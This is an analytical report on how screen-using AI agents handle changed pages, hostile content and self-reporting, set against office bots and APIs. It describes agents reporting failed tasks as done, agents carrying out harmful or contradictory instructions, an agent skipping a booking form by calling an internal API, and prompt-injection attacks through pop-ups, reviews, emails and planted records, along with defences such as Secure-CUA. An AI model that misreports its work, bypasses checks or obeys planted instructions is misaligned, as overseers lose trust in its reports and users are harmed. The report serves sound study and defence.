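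The firm could find the silent failure sooner by having someone compare 20 randomly chosen entries with the original invoices each day. Each entry has a 97% chance of being right, so the chance that all 20 are right is about 54% (0.97^20), and the check has about a 46% chance of catching the fault on any given day. Finding the fault takes 2.2 days on average, by which time the bot has made about 26 wrong entries. The chance that nobody has found it after five days is 5%.

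A rarer fault takes longer to find but does less damage each day. If only 0.3% of the entries were wrong, the same check would take about 17 working days on average to find an error, and the bot would have made about 21 errors by then. Unless the fault is very common, checking one entry in 20 lets through roughly 20 errors before someone finds the first. Whether that is acceptable depends on the task, since 20 wrong invoices are a nuisance but 20 payments to the wrong people could be very expensive.

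These figures assume that the sample is random and that the checker recognises every wrong entry. But someone who has checked thousands of correct entries may become careless. Checking only the first 20 invoices each morning could also miss the fault if the suppliers that offer discounts usually send their invoices in the afternoon.

A better check for this fault would be to compare the day's total in the accounts with the total on the original invoices. The 12 wrong amounts would almost certainly make the totals differ on the first day. This check fits the effect view, since it works the same way whether a bot, an AI agent or an API made the entries. But the invoice total has to come from a source other than the bot, such as the suppliers' own files, because the two totals will agree if the bot adds up the amounts it read from the wrong column.

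## Whether AI agents cope with changed screens and report their own failures

An AI agent would probably have coped with the wholesaler's new "Discount" column by rereading the headings and finding the amount owed in its new place. Recent experiments suggest that agents handle such changes fairly well. They are much worse at reporting that a task has gone wrong, so a firm that replaced its bots with agents could have fewer failures overall but more that go unnoticed.

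### Finding a button by its purpose

An agent starts from the purpose of the step, whereas a bot follows a selector. To send a payment, the agent looks for a control on the current page that would do so, using the label, icon, position and surrounding text together. A redesign that removes one of these clues usually leaves the others. If a bank renames its "Confirm payment" button "Send money" and moves it to the top of the page, selectors based on either the name or the position fail, but the agent can still find the button if it recognises that the two labels mean the same thing.

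Changes to hidden identifiers don't affect an agent that works from screenshots. The AddressBook login button that broke a test script looked the same as before, so an agent would have clicked it. The agent would also have read the label "Company" before typing the company's name.

But this flexibility can hide a failure that would otherwise be obvious. An agent that cannot find the "Confirm payment" button keeps looking, and it may instead click a button that saves the payment as a draft.

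An agent that understands a page can still fail if the page changes after the agent has looked at it. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tests this with pages that change while the agent is reasoning. In one task, a login code changes from 5858 to 2860, and the agent types 5858. In another, something elsewhere on the page pushes the target aside, so the agent's click misses. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a short delay between checking the screen and acting on it can cause a failure. A website will at least show an error when it rejects an old code, but clicking a neighbouring button by mistake may not produce one.

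### The same task on an altered page

In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents 207 tasks on copies of websites and Android apps. The agents attempted each task three times on the normal page and three times with a disturbance, such as a pop-up, a delay or a misleading label. An agent passed if any of its three attempts succeeded, so the scores are higher than the success rate a user would see from a single attempt.

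Every agent did worse on the altered pages. The five that worked on websites succeeded 14% to 43% less often, and the two phone agents 36% and 79% less often. Successes fell by 16% when the appearance, visibility or position of items on the screen changed, by 23% when clicks had unexpected results, by 27% when wording was misleading or contradictory, and by 35% when there were delays and interruptions. Blurring a page or turning it grey made almost no difference. No agent succeeded when a phone call came in, though this must have been tested on a small number of tasks.

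Visual changes tended to reduce performance less for agents that clicked at coordinates than for agents that used the page's structure. Coordinates are less fragile for an agent than for a bot because the agent works them out again from each screenshot. Wu and colleagues treat the link between agent design and performance loss as exploratory because the seven agents also differed in other ways.

Yin, Guan and colleagues used a stricter test in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026). They ran 519 tasks on seven websites they hosted themselves, once on the normal site and once with a change that a competent user could notice and work around. A program then checked the data stored by the website, so an agent got no credit if the page only looked right.

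Altering the screens lowered the pass rates of six agents by an average of 22.9 percentage points. The strongest agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, had its pass rate fall from 72.1% to 44.5%. People attempted 140 of the tasks, and their pass rate fell from 76.4% to 66.4%. When they repeated the same tasks straight afterwards, the alterations lowered their pass rate by only 5.7 points.

Many of these alterations were server or network faults, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of a redesign. The results for particular skills are more useful. Pass rates fell by 3 to 14 points when an alteration hid or blocked the obvious route and the agent had to find another, and by 25 to 39 points when the agent had to check whether an action had worked. The drop for hidden routes understates the difficulty a little, because agents failed many of those tasks even on the normal site. They failed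 about a third of the ones they could normally do once the site was altered.

The alteration that caused the most failures made a website appear to accept a change without saving it. Agents failed 70% of these runs, mostly because they did not recheck the stored data. A bot or a program calling an API would probably have accepted the false reply too, since it came over the network in the same form as a real one. This result is a reason not to rely on a single confirmation from any interface.

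In both experiments, the researchers designed the disturbances themselves. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) notes that studies of this kind mostly test artificial or temporary changes. The Waterloo researchers retested their repaired scripts on real websites after six months of ordinary updates, but neither team did this with agents, so the figures for scripts and agents can't be compared directly. A broken script also keeps failing until someone repairs it, whereas an agent that fails once may succeed on a later attempt.

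That flexibility makes an agent's work harder to review. Wu and colleagues counted the steps they would have to add, remove or replace to turn an agent's run on an altered page into its run on the normal one. Even when both runs succeeded, these changes averaged 81% of the number of steps in the normal run. Some of this variation would presumably appear between two runs on an unchanged page. Still, a supervisor who approved one run could not check later ones by looking for differences from it.

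### Scores on long tasks

In July 2026, the start-up Steelman Labs argued in *Computer use is far from solved* that agents were still unreliable, because the best model finished only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. This benchmark compares AI systems on 108 long desktop tasks, such as submitting an expense claim or filling in a visa form. According to Epoch AI, the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. A program checks about 27 points per task. The strict score counts only tasks in which the agent got every point right, while the partial score also gives credit for tasks it got partly right.

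The 20.6% was a strict score for Claude Opus 4.8, from the *OSWorld2.0* paper itself. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, listed several higher ones in late November:

| Model | Partial score | Strict score | Who ran it, and how |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's makers, standard settings |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, which helped make the benchmark |
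| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not listed | OpenAI, on the tasks that need no internet |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

The share of jobs finished completely has risen from about a fifth to about a third, or to 42% on Anthropic's modified version. The rows are not a fair ranking because the conditions differ. Agents are also getting faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

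Fable 5.1 finished 41.7% of tasks and scored 77.9% overall. If it received full credit for the tasks it finished, it must have averaged about 62% on the others. On average, then, a failed task was more than half done, such as an expense claim with the right amounts but a missing receipt, and someone who glances at the result will see mostly correct work.

Steel.dev's list has no results for the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November. Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional tasks, does include them. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for version 1.1 of the exam, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 47.5%, Fable 5.2 46.9% and Alibaba's Qwen 4 46.7%. Steelman Labs quoted 26.2% as the best result in July, but the exam's makers keep renewing its tasks, so that figure may not be comparable with the newer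 scores.

Agents do much better on short jobs. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and the best system at 90.2% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld. The usual reference score for people is 72.4%.

These scores measure more than clicking. Steelman Labs describes an OSWorld 2.0 task in which GPT-5.5 had to book a hotel suite. The model read the website's code, found the internal API behind the page and sent the reservation there directly. Steelman Labs is developing a product that concentrates on clicking, so it has an interest in criticising these scores. The behaviour still matters for oversight. A redesign of the page would not affect such an agent, but a user watching the screen would see no booking form being filled in, and any checks built into the form would not run.

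### Failed runs that end in "done"

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) measured how an agent described its own failures. The agent, which used the Qwen 3.7-Plus model, attempted 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks. It fully solved 290 and achieved a mean score of 82.9%, above the human reference. Of the 71 failures, 64 (90%) ended with the agent claiming success. Six ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped the other.

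The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model. In 61 of the 64 false claims, it mentioned no obstacle, yet it had often noted trouble in its written reasoning. In one failed run it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles", and later reported that it had finished.

Kumar and colleagues found no evidence that the agent was deliberately deceiving anyone. In a separate first stage, the agent inspected the computer without changing anything, and it refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. The failure to report came later, once the agent had begun work and had to judge the result.

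Yin and colleagues found similar results on altered websites. In 75% of the six agents' failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of the runs it declared finished on altered sites had failed. These figures are slightly weaker evidence of false reports than Kumar and colleagues' count, because an agent might declare a run finished and explain that it could not do the job.

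Three other agents in the same study received only screenshots. Most of their failures (57%) were of another kind, such as repeating an action until the run reached its limit. An overseer can notice these failures more easily, but these agents also completed far fewer tasks.

Agents often have the information they need to recognise a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of long tasks that is not limited to screens, found that in 72% of failed runs, evidence contradicting the error was available before the failure occurred. In 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all failed runs, no agent acted on the evidence.

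Coding agents, which work mainly with files and commands, also overstate their results. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the false claims exaggerated how well the task had gone. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had not put the work where the user had asked. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic now measures false claims of completion before releasing its models, and OpenAI lists overclaiming among the misbehaviour it finds in coding work.

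This weakens one argument for APIs. If agents also misreport their work in files and commands, moving them from screens to APIs may not make their reports honest. None of these studies compared the same model's reports on the same tasks done through a screen and through an API, a comparison that would settle the matter.

### When the benchmark is wrong

Some of these supposed failures may have been successes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) audited 150 recorded runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models judged every run from its screenshots, actions and reasoning. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

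They concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the scoring program rejected its answer. In 4.7%, the task itself was broken, such as one that asked for the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery. In *VeriCUA* (2026), the checking system passed 28 OSWorld runs that the official program had failed, and about 18 of them were real successes.

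Scoring errors at this rate would not account for most of the false reports. In the audit, 14% of the recorded OSWorld failures were actually successes. If the same was true of the 71 failures recorded by Kumar and colleagues, about 10 were successes. Even if the agent claimed success in all 10, it also claimed success in 54 of the 61 real failures, or 89%.

Dong and colleagues also looked for the earliest decisive mistake in each of the 122 real failures. Problems with checking results and responding to them accounted for 39.3%, and poor planning for 35.2%. Errors in carrying out the plan, which include clicking the wrong place or control, accounted for only 13.9%. The most common single mistake was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

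These shares are approximate, because the two AI judges agreed only moderately about causes. Most of the runs also came from a collection published in 2025, so newer agents may make a different mix of mistakes. But the finding fits the experiments on altered pages, in which agents coped better with a hidden button than with a false confirmation. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it cannot show how often benchmarks count bad work as a success.

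### Carrying on when the situation should stop the agent

An agent may also complete a task that it should have questioned. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) calls this blind goal-directedness and introduces a benchmark, BLIND-ACT, to measure it. The benchmark has 90 tasks in three groups of 30. In one group, a harmless request becomes harmful in context, as when the user asks the agent to post the contents of a file that turns out to contain a threat. Tasks in another group leave out important information. One asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder, but the folder holds two scripts, and agents that guessed from the names often deleted all the files. Tasks in the third group are contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone full access to them.

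Across nine models, agents tried to do the undesirable thing in 80.8% of the tasks and fully carried it out in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 tried least often, in 63.3% of tasks. Agents tried most often on contradictory and impossible tasks (87.4%) but succeeded least often on them (28.9%), partly because many of these tasks were impossible to complete.

Small models looked safer than they were because they lacked the skill to complete many of the undesirable actions they attempted. Llama 3.2 11B attempted the undesirable action in 88.8% of tasks but completed it in only 17.7%. Telling agents to consider safety and context reduced the average attempt rate to 65.2%, and telling them to pause and reflect before each action reduced it to 61.4%.

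The researchers refined the tasks in trial runs until the tasks reliably provoked this behaviour, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an agent would do such things in ordinary office work. They are better evidence that agents do not reliably stop to ask.

AI agents may keep trying to carry out an impossible instruction, a risk that office bots mostly don't have because they stop at a step they cannot perform. When asked to create an impossibly large disk partition, some agents in BLIND-ACT tried other tools after the first one rejected the request, and in some runs the virtual computer could no longer start.

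Ding and colleagues tested a similar weakness in April 2026 with OS-BLIND, a set of 300 tasks in which every instruction is innocent. Of these, 159 involve deceptive or illegal content on the screen. In the other 141, the agent itself causes harm while doing a normal-looking job, for example by forwarding someone outside the company a document that contains passwords.

Most of the agents Ding and colleagues tested caused harm in over 90% of the 300 tasks, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 73.0%. On the 141 without hostile content, the harm rate averaged across categories was 62.4% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 40.4% for Claude 4.5 Opus. They counted a task as harmful if any of three attempts caused harm, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower.

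When Claude refused, it usually did so in the first few steps. Once it had started a task, it rarely stopped, even when the danger appeared on the screen later. Results were worse when the work was divided among several AI models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 73.0% to 92.7% in a system where one model planned and another operated the screen, because the second model received only small instructions that looked harmless.

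Ordinary disturbances can also make agents act less safely. Wu and colleagues recorded how often agents avoided actions that the researchers had marked as unsafe for each task. The share of safe runs fell from 98.6% on normal pages to 78.6% on altered ones for Anthropic's computer-use agent, and from 100% to 54.3% for one of the phone agents.

Companies have since replaced all the models tested in BLIND-ACT and OS-BLIND, and newer ones appear to be more careful. In OpenAI's own safety test for computer use, which uses tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of tasks, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. These results deserve some caution because OpenAI was testing its own product and competitors can't inspect the tasks. Still, a ninefold improvement on its previous model suggests that training can reduce this problem considerably.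 The test doesn't show whether Astra would do as well on BLIND-ACT, which measures different behaviour.

### An invented comparison: 400 tasks

Suppose an office gives the same 400 tasks to a bot and to an AI agent. The bot completes 340, stops with an error on 56 and gets 4 wrong without reporting an error. The agent completes 380, but reports 12 of its 20 failures as done.

| Result | Bot | Agent |
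|---|---:|---:|
| Completed correctly | 340 | 380 |
| Stopped or reported as failed | 56 | 8 |
| Wrong, but recorded as done | 4 | 12 |

The agent fails a third as often as the bot but leaves three times as many hidden errors. To leave only 4 hidden errors, it would have to complete about 98.3% of the tasks or report only 20% of its failures as done.

The agent leaves the staff with 48 fewer reported failures but 8 more hidden errors, so it is the better choice if a hidden error is less than six times as bad as a reported failure. If redoing a failed task takes five minutes, that threshold is equivalent to losing half an hour per hidden error. A misspelt address in a customer list would probably be less bad than that, and a payment to the wrong account could be far worse. If the agent instead reported 90% of its failed tasks as done, as Kumar and colleagues' agent did, it would leave 18 hidden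 errors, and the threshold would fall to just under four times as bad as a reported failure.

The agent's errors may also be harder to find and fix. A bot's silent errors often share a cause, such as a moved column, so finding one leads the staff to the rest. An agent's 12 errors could be unrelated. If the staff checked a random 20 of the 392 tasks that the agent recorded as done, they would have a little under a 50% chance of finding any error, and finding one would give them little help in locating the other 11.

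Screen changes are therefore less of a problem for AI agents than they were for office bots, at least when a designer has only moved, renamed or restyled things. Silent failure is a bigger problem with agents. Broken test scripts usually stopped, whereas most of the failures in Kumar and colleagues' experiment ended with the agent reporting success.

This is a serious difficulty for the screen view, which depends on agents admitting when they are stuck. Better models fail less often, but an overseer still can't rely on the agent to report the failures that remain. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that an independent judge and a fresh check of the system the agent had been working on could catch most of the errors it studied. For the timber supplier's invoice, the bookkeeper would look for the 4,200 euros in the bank's own list of payments before accepting the agent's report.

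## What happens when the screen shows an agent hostile content

AI agents misread pages and report success on tasks they failed, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In a prompt injection attack, someone who can put words or pictures on the screen may be able to make the agent take a harmful action of the attacker's choice, such as paying a stranger.

### Why an agent can't easily tell who wrote what

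A shop's product page contains the shop's buttons and labels, but also customers' reviews, sellers' descriptions and advertisements. An email program displays its "Reply" button next to text from anyone who knows the address. A screenshot combines all of this into one picture that doesn't label who wrote which part. The agent has to infer that from how each part looks, and whoever wrote the hostile part also chose its appearance. The element tree distinguishes a button from a paragraph, but it doesn't record who wrote the paragraph.

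Choudhary and colleagues, who developed Secure-CUA, give the example of a shop owner who asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's "Description" field. The review might contain an instruction to use the "Title" field instead, and the agent might obey it. Or the agent might correctly choose "Description", but a misleading advertisement could make it click in the wrong place. The researchers compare this to cross-site scripting, an older attack in which a browser runs a stranger's text as a program.

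An attacker doesn't have to break into anything to reach an agent. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can send an email or write a seller's page. An attacker can leave the same hostile text in many places without knowing whose agents will read it or what those agents will be doing. An agent that obeys the text acts in its user's session, with its user's authority.

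Malware that draws over a phone's screen deceives people in a similar way, because they act on an image that someone else controls. But content aimed at an agent may not be well hidden. Cao and colleagues think people would usually spot the attacks in their tests, but they assume the user has given the agent a task and stopped watching.

### From pop-ups to complete attacks

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) was an early test of whether agents would click on things they should ignore. It added pop-ups to 50 easy OSWorld tasks and 72 easy tasks on copies of websites, and tested agents based on five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared, and they completed 47% fewer tasks. Telling them to ignore pop-ups, or labelling the pop-ups as advertisements, reduced the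 clicks by a quarter at most.

The 86% is close to a worst case, because the researchers assumed the attacker knew what the user had asked for. When the attacker had to guess the request from the screen, the agents clicked only about a third of the time. The clicks had no further effect, so the experiment measured how often agents were distracted, not whether an attacker could steal anything.

To study the consequences of attacks, Cao and colleagues built 306 test pages that imitated Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. Each page displayed a hostile instruction where a stranger could plausibly put one, such as in an advertisement, a chat message or an email. The user's request was always harmless. In 54.9% of cases, the attacker wanted the agent both to leak private data and to do something unauthorised, such as deleting a file. The other cases had only one of those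 goals.

The researchers tested eight agents. Two used Claude models that could operate the whole computer, and the other six worked only in a browser. To decide whether an agent had completed the attacker's task, the researchers used votes from three language models given the record of each run. The verdicts matched human ones 95% of the time. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against four of the agents.

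| Imitated site | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whole computer | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser only | GPT-5, browser only | Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 31.7% | 100% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Booking.com | 36.7% | 98.3% | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| BBC News | 16.7% | 96.5% | 96.5% | 84.2% |
| Messenger | 46.2% | 16.7% | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Email | 37.2% | 36.7% | 50.0% | 46.7% |

Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rates for the whole-computer agents to Anthropic's training and to an extra layer of protection around the model. Training can't explain the difference between the two Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents, because they use the same model. The extra layer may explain it, but the two groups of agents also faced different test cases, and on Messenger the whole-computer agent did worse than the other.

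The agents were more likely to obey the attacker when the attacker's task resembled the user's. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when the user had asked for replies to emails, compared with 16.7% when the user had asked only for a summary. An agent that pays bills may therefore be especially vulnerable to a false instruction about a payment.

The Claude agents with access to the whole computer explicitly recognised attacks by email in fewer than 16% of cases. Even when such an attack failed, the user would usually have received no warning. Adding a warning about attacks to the agents' standing instructions lowered the attacks' success rate for some combinations of agent and site and raised it for others.

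Yang, Shao and colleagues also found high rates in *RiOSWorld*, which tested ten models from the same period. On average, the agents completed the risky action in 57.2% of tasks with pop-ups, 83.7% of those with phishing pages and 88.9% of those with planted text. The researchers had favoured tasks that often triggered the risk, so an agent in ordinary use would presumably take risky actions much less often.

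### Whether a person would have noticed

The screen view relies partly on users watching their agents and stepping in. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared six agents with 39 people on the same hostile pages. They altered each of 39 tasks from 19 websites, including airline, health service and government sites, in six ways to produce 234 pages. The agents had instructions to protect the user's privacy, and both the agents and the people used an invented person's details.

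One alteration hid an instruction in a long privacy policy, along with a plausible reason for collecting data that the task did not need. It worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 74% of tasks, on GPT-4o in 67% and on OpenAI's Operator in 18%. Of the 39 people, 38 accepted the policy, and 35 (90%) then entered inappropriate data.

These figures measure slightly different things. The researchers counted an agent as deceived if it carried out the hidden instruction, but a person counted as deceived just by accepting the policy and then entering data the task did not require. The people may have skimmed the policy and never seen the instruction. They also had no personal data at stake, and the researchers deliberately left it unclear which details they should enter.

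People and agents had different weaknesses. Emotional appeals persuaded about two-thirds of the people to take a paid membership but almost never worked on agents. When the site had already selected the membership, agents left it selected in 74% to 100% of tasks. For people, the paper gives 36% in one place and 77% in another, so it is unclear whether they were better at noticing the preselected membership.

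Operator resisted most of the attacks, but it completed only 26% to 51% of the tasks, depending on the alteration. Some of its apparent safety may have come from failing before it could do harm.

This is evidence against relying on a user watching the screen to catch hostile content, at least when it looks like ordinary paperwork. A bookkeeper might well stop an agent from clicking a strange pop-up, but has probably accepted hundreds of privacy policies without reading them and would have little reason to stop an agent from accepting another.

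### Newer models and persistent attackers

Companies have since replaced nearly all of these models. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) argues that the high attack success rates in published research (42% to 98%) come mostly from retired models and from the most vulnerable model in each study. In its own tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all 140 multi-step attacks failed.

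Those attacks used fixed, handwritten templates. A real attacker can rewrite the text after a failure and try again, so a model that resists a known set of attacks may still be vulnerable.

VentureBeat reports figures on repeated attacks against Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests). When the model used a graphical interface with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

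If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 98% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts (1 − 0.822^20). The actual success rate was lower than that even after 200 attempts, which suggests that some situations were much harder to exploit than others. Even so, the safeguards stopped fewer than half of the persistent attacks.

Anthropic has since reported much better results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, reports that no attacks on browser agents succeeded across 129 test scenarios, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

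The browser result is impressive, but attacks may still sometimes work. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, no successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers will also look for methods that the testers did not try. The results for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 are not directly comparable, because one test used a graphical interface and the other a browser, and the number of attempts differed greatly (15 versus 200).

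OpenAI also reports progress, describing GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, though that comparison doesn't show how often attacks still succeed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Even a very low success rate can be a problem when an attack is easy to repeat. If 50,000 agents read a hostile review and 0.1% of them followed its instructions, the attacker would have 50 victims. Agents that use the same model may also share its weaknesses, so an attack that works on one user's agent could work on many others.

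### Secure-CUA: deciding before reading

The researchers behind Secure-CUA, who work at Google and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, did not try to train a model to recognise attacks. Instead, they designed their system, published in October 2026, so that the model choosing the actions never reads strangers' text. For the shop owner's request to copy a review, it works as follows:

1. Software covers every part of the page that a stranger could have written. The review becomes a blank box with a number, say 7.
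2. A model that receives only the covered page writes a short program for the next action. The program specifies that the text in box 7 should go into the "Description" field.
3. A separate model reads box 7 and returns its text. For other tasks, the program could ask for a yes or no, a number, or a choice from a fixed list.
4. Another model finds the "Description" field on the covered page.
5. The software clicks the field, inserts the text and updates the page, and the process begins again with a new program.

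If the review contains an instruction to use the "Title" field, it just becomes part of the product's description. The program has already set where the text goes, and the model that finds the field is not given the review or the advertisements.

Choudhary and colleagues prove that strangers' content can influence an action only in ways the program allowed before that content was read. The guarantee holds for runs of any finite length, even if the attacker knows how the system works and adapts to what the agent does.

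The proof holds only if the labels identify everything an attacker could control and the software covers it properly. The website's developer, the browser and the operating system must also be trustworthy, and the model that finds buttons must be accurate on the covered page. Labelling alone took a lot of work. The researchers wrote 231 rule entries by hand for four websites, including 123 for the administration pages of one online shop.

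These assumptions exclude some realistic attacks. On a phishing site, the criminal is the website's developer, so the rules would treat the criminal's buttons and forms as trusted. They would also trust a paid membership that a shop has selected in advance.

Secure-CUA also doesn't check whether information is true. Suppose a thief sends the furniture maker a convincing invoice in the timber supplier's name but with the thief's account number. The agent could commit to copying the account number from the invoice, do so, and pay the thief without violating the guarantee. To prevent this, someone has to compare the number with the supplier's known account.

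The researchers tested how Secure-CUA affects performance, using 400 tasks and three recent models. They ran each task five times per model, for a total of 6,000 runs. Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of the tasks, compared with 55.12% for an ordinary agent. It took about three times as long on average and used 10.3% more tokens. The difference in completed tasks was larger for some combinations of model and site, ranging from 13.4 percentage points worse with Claude Opus 5 on one site to 20.4 points better with Gemini 3.8 Flash on another.

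An earlier system, CaMeL-CUA, completed only 13.17%. It writes one program for the whole task in advance, so it has trouble adapting when a page is not as expected. It also lets the model that locates buttons read untrusted content. Choudhary and colleagues exploited this in a test where the agent was supposed to upvote a forum post. In four of five runs, planted content made it downvote another post instead, although its program had not changed.

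Secure-CUA was tested only on pages without attacks, so the only evidence for its security is the proof. An experiment with real attackers could show whether the proof's assumptions hold in practice, for instance whether the handwritten rules missed part of a page. The small drop in completed tasks is still good news for the screen view, because it suggests that an agent can do useful work on a page without letting strangers influence what it does next.

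### Training an agent to be capable and safe

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to handle danger on its own. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 2,740 recordings of computer tasks. In 2,199 of these, an agent completed an ordinary task. In 460, it avoided a planted hazard, such as a deceptive pop-up or a phishing page, and still finished the task. In the other 81, it refused because the request was harmful or there was no safe way to complete it.

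The researchers then measured how many OSWorld tasks the model completed and how many tasks it got through without causing harm in OS-BLIND, Ding and colleagues' set of innocent requests. They also trained versions of the model on only some of the recordings.

| Training | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND tasks without harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| None beyond the original model | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
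| Ordinary tasks and avoided hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then further practice on ordinary tasks | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Learning to complete more tasks barely made the model safer by itself. The 81 refusals accounted for most of the improvement, though they made up only 3% of the recordings. Replacing the recordings of avoided hazards with more refusals left the model about as safe, but it completed only 43.2% of the OSWorld tasks.

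Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the safety score counts a task as free of harm whether the agent finished it safely, refused it or got stuck, so the 64.3% doesn't show how often the model did the job safely. The score also reflects more than resistance to prompt injection, because nearly half of the OS-BLIND tasks contain no hostile content.

The trained model still caused harm in more than a third of the tasks. Training can make attacks less likely to succeed, but unlike Secure-CUA it offers no guarantee, so developers usually combine it with other protections. OpenAI's 2025 *Operator System Card* describes an agent that refuses some high-risk tasks and asks for confirmation before critical actions, while a separate system monitors it for threats. Cao and colleagues propose a second model that compares each action with the user's request before the agent performs it. A confirmation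 request gives the user a chance to notice that a payment has the wrong recipient, but the fine-print experiment suggests people will approve some things without reading them.

### What a structured API changes

A structured API removes one of the two dangers in the review example. An API request keeps the operation, the destination and the text separate, so the hostile review goes into a text field, which the server doesn't search for instructions. An advertisement can't cause a wrong click because there is nothing to click. Choudhary and colleagues note that trusted code connects each named operation to its effect, so no model has to find the right button in a screenshot.

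But a model still chooses which operation to call, and it often has to read strangers' text to do so. A hostile email contains the same words whether the agent receives it from an API or from a webmail page. The API can mark those words as data by putting them in a field called "body", but the model may still follow instructions in them.

Reco, a security company, planted a false internal note in a potential customer's record in a customer database, then asked an agent using Anthropic's Fable model to draft a follow-up message. The agent had explicit instructions to treat the contents of records as data and never obey them, but it followed the note and searched for a deal with an unrelated company. The search was a properly formed call to a named operation, so checking the types of its inputs would not have stopped it. The example shows that a structured API doesn't prevent such failures,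 but one example can't show how common they are, and Reco has a commercial interest in finding them.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also reports that, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against attacks typed directly into the chat but higher ones against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content.

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are more favourable to the API view. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed, even without extra safeguards, whereas most persistent attacks on the graphical interface succeeded. However, the two tests involved different work, so the interface may not be the only reason for the difference.

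An API can also make a defence like Secure-CUA easier to build. If a shop's API returns reviews in a separate field, a program can identify them as customers' text without anyone writing rules to find them on the page. The program can then copy a review elsewhere without showing it to the model. This doesn't help when the task requires judging the text, such as deciding which customer complaints are urgent.

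A credential that limits whom the furniture maker's agent can pay would not protect the firm's email. If the agent could read the inbox and send messages through an email API, a hostile message could still cause it to forward the supplier's prices to a competitor.

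## Whether a service can tell an agent from its user

The furniture maker's bank can apply special rules to AI agents only if it knows when an agent is using its service. If the agent works through the bookkeeper's own browser, the bank receives very little information that would reveal the agent. The bank can try to guess from the agent's behaviour, or it can rely on the agent to identify itself. Companies in China and the United States have been in disputes since 2025 over whether agents should have to identify themselves.

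### What reaches the service

When a bookkeeper logs in to a bank's website, the bank's server gives the browser a cookie, a string of characters that the browser sends back with each later request. The bank treats every request with that cookie as the bookkeeper's. If an agent clicks "Confirm payment" in the same browser, the browser sends the same request, with the same cookie and from the same internet address, as it would if the bookkeeper had clicked.

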